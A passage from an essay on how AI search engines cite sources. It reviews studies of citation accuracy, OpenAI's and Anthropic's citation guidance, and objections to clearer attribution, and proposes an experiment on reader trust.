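Other recent results vary widely:

- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers by three models. The papers fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model had cited the wrong paper.
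- *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a study of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, about 11% of which lacked sufficient support.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives citation accuracy on one test as 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another test, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

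These figures do not show which engine is best, because the questions and the judges differed. Agnoli and colleagues note that the study with the 11% figure asked much simpler questions than theirs. How a study counts partial support matters at least as much. Of the biomedical citations, 37% look sound if only full support counts, and 84% if partial support counts too.

More searching does not seem to make a model's citations more reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers blame information overload, though longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support.

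Agnoli and colleagues had a language model score the overviews' medical answers against criteria that doctors had written. The scores were unrelated to how well the citations supported the text, and overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest. This may be because Google's model answers from its training and finds matching links afterwards. If so, a link would show readers where to check a claim but not where the model got it.

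### OpenAI's rules on sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One sample answer, about American school test scores, names the College Board's annual report in the text and adds a citation, so readers learn the source without clicking. The document also mentions ChatGPT's general disclaimer, which puts part of the responsibility on users by asking them to check important facts.

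OpenAI has since revised these rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports another revision on 29 October, which made honesty and transparency one of five core values and dropped most of the detailed style guidance. A broad value can cover unforeseen cases, but outsiders will find it harder to test than a rule about quotations or dates.

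OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* gives more specific advice to developers who build products on its models. It recommends telling the model to cite only sources that directly support the text, never to invent a source's identifier, and to describe disagreements between sources accurately. These instructions closely match the broadcasters' toolkit.

Other parts of the guide fit the toolkit less well. One suggested prompt puts citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so readers can't always tell which sentence a link supports. Another puts them at the end of each supported sentence, which is better for accountability. These instructions also cover only links, so a developer could follow them and still produce an answer that doesn't name any of its sources in the text.

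The guide's optional rules for choosing sources partly contradict each other. One rule is that the model should ignore less reputable sites unless they are the only source, but another is that it should not ignore a relevant source because of low quality.

Onweller and colleagues describe Citations, a feature Anthropic offers developers that returns references to exact passages in a source document. Readers can then compare a claim with a few lines instead of a whole page, but they still have to judge whether the claim represents those lines fairly.

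### Objections to the proposed behaviours

The most obvious drawback is longer answers. The rewritten hospital answer has 68 words, compared with 37 for the original. Many people use AI because it is quick, and some will stop reading before they reach the caveats. Engines can save space by cutting material that doesn't bear on the question, but careful attribution will usually take more words than a bare statement.

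Few readers open the links in an answer, which is a reason to name the source in the sentence, where people can see it without clicking, rather than add more links. Links can still help readers who never open them, because a journalist or a rival company may follow one, find a mistake and publicise it.

Another worry is that engines will defer to institutions that are sometimes wrong. One of the AI-generated reviews in Al Kalbani and colleagues' study described the Spanish plume as warm, moist air. Several published articles do the same, but the scientists who first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool repeated an error in the literature, and better citations would not have corrected it.

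An engine can name a source without deferring to it. It can attribute a claim to the White House, a medical journal or a blogger in the same way, and readers can then discount whichever they distrust. Deference comes from rules about which sources to prefer, such as OpenAI's optional advice that more than half of citations should come from widely recognised authoritative outlets. Such rules may keep out a lot of unreliable material, but they can also exclude an outsider who is right.

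A harder objection is that links can make a bad answer look sound. In the experiments on AI answers, references modestly raised trust, and a single faulty one made little difference. If over 40% of an engine's cited statements lack support, more links could increase misplaced trust. The engine should therefore check that a page supports a sentence before showing the link, and remove the sentence or the link if it doesn't.

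That check would take time and make mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues compared their program with human judges on 100 statements and found 19 disagreements, 16 of which were cases where the program rejected a statement that people considered supported. An engine that relied on it would delete some supported sentences along with the unsupported ones.

Marking particular claims as doubtful may do more than a disclaimer about the whole product to help readers trust the right ones. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting doubtful statements lowered trust, while in Greussing and colleagues' experiment, a general warning about a chatbot's data made no clear difference. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

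Al Kalbani and colleagues asked experts to rate the quality of AI-written reviews, so their study does not show how ordinary readers would respond to clearer attribution. Researchers could test this by randomly showing people one of the two versions of the hospital answer and asking a day later who had done the reporting, as the British tracking study did with news articles. They could also add an unsupported claim to some of the answers. If clearer attribution works, more people should name the local newspaper, and trust should fall mainly in the answers with the unsupported claim.
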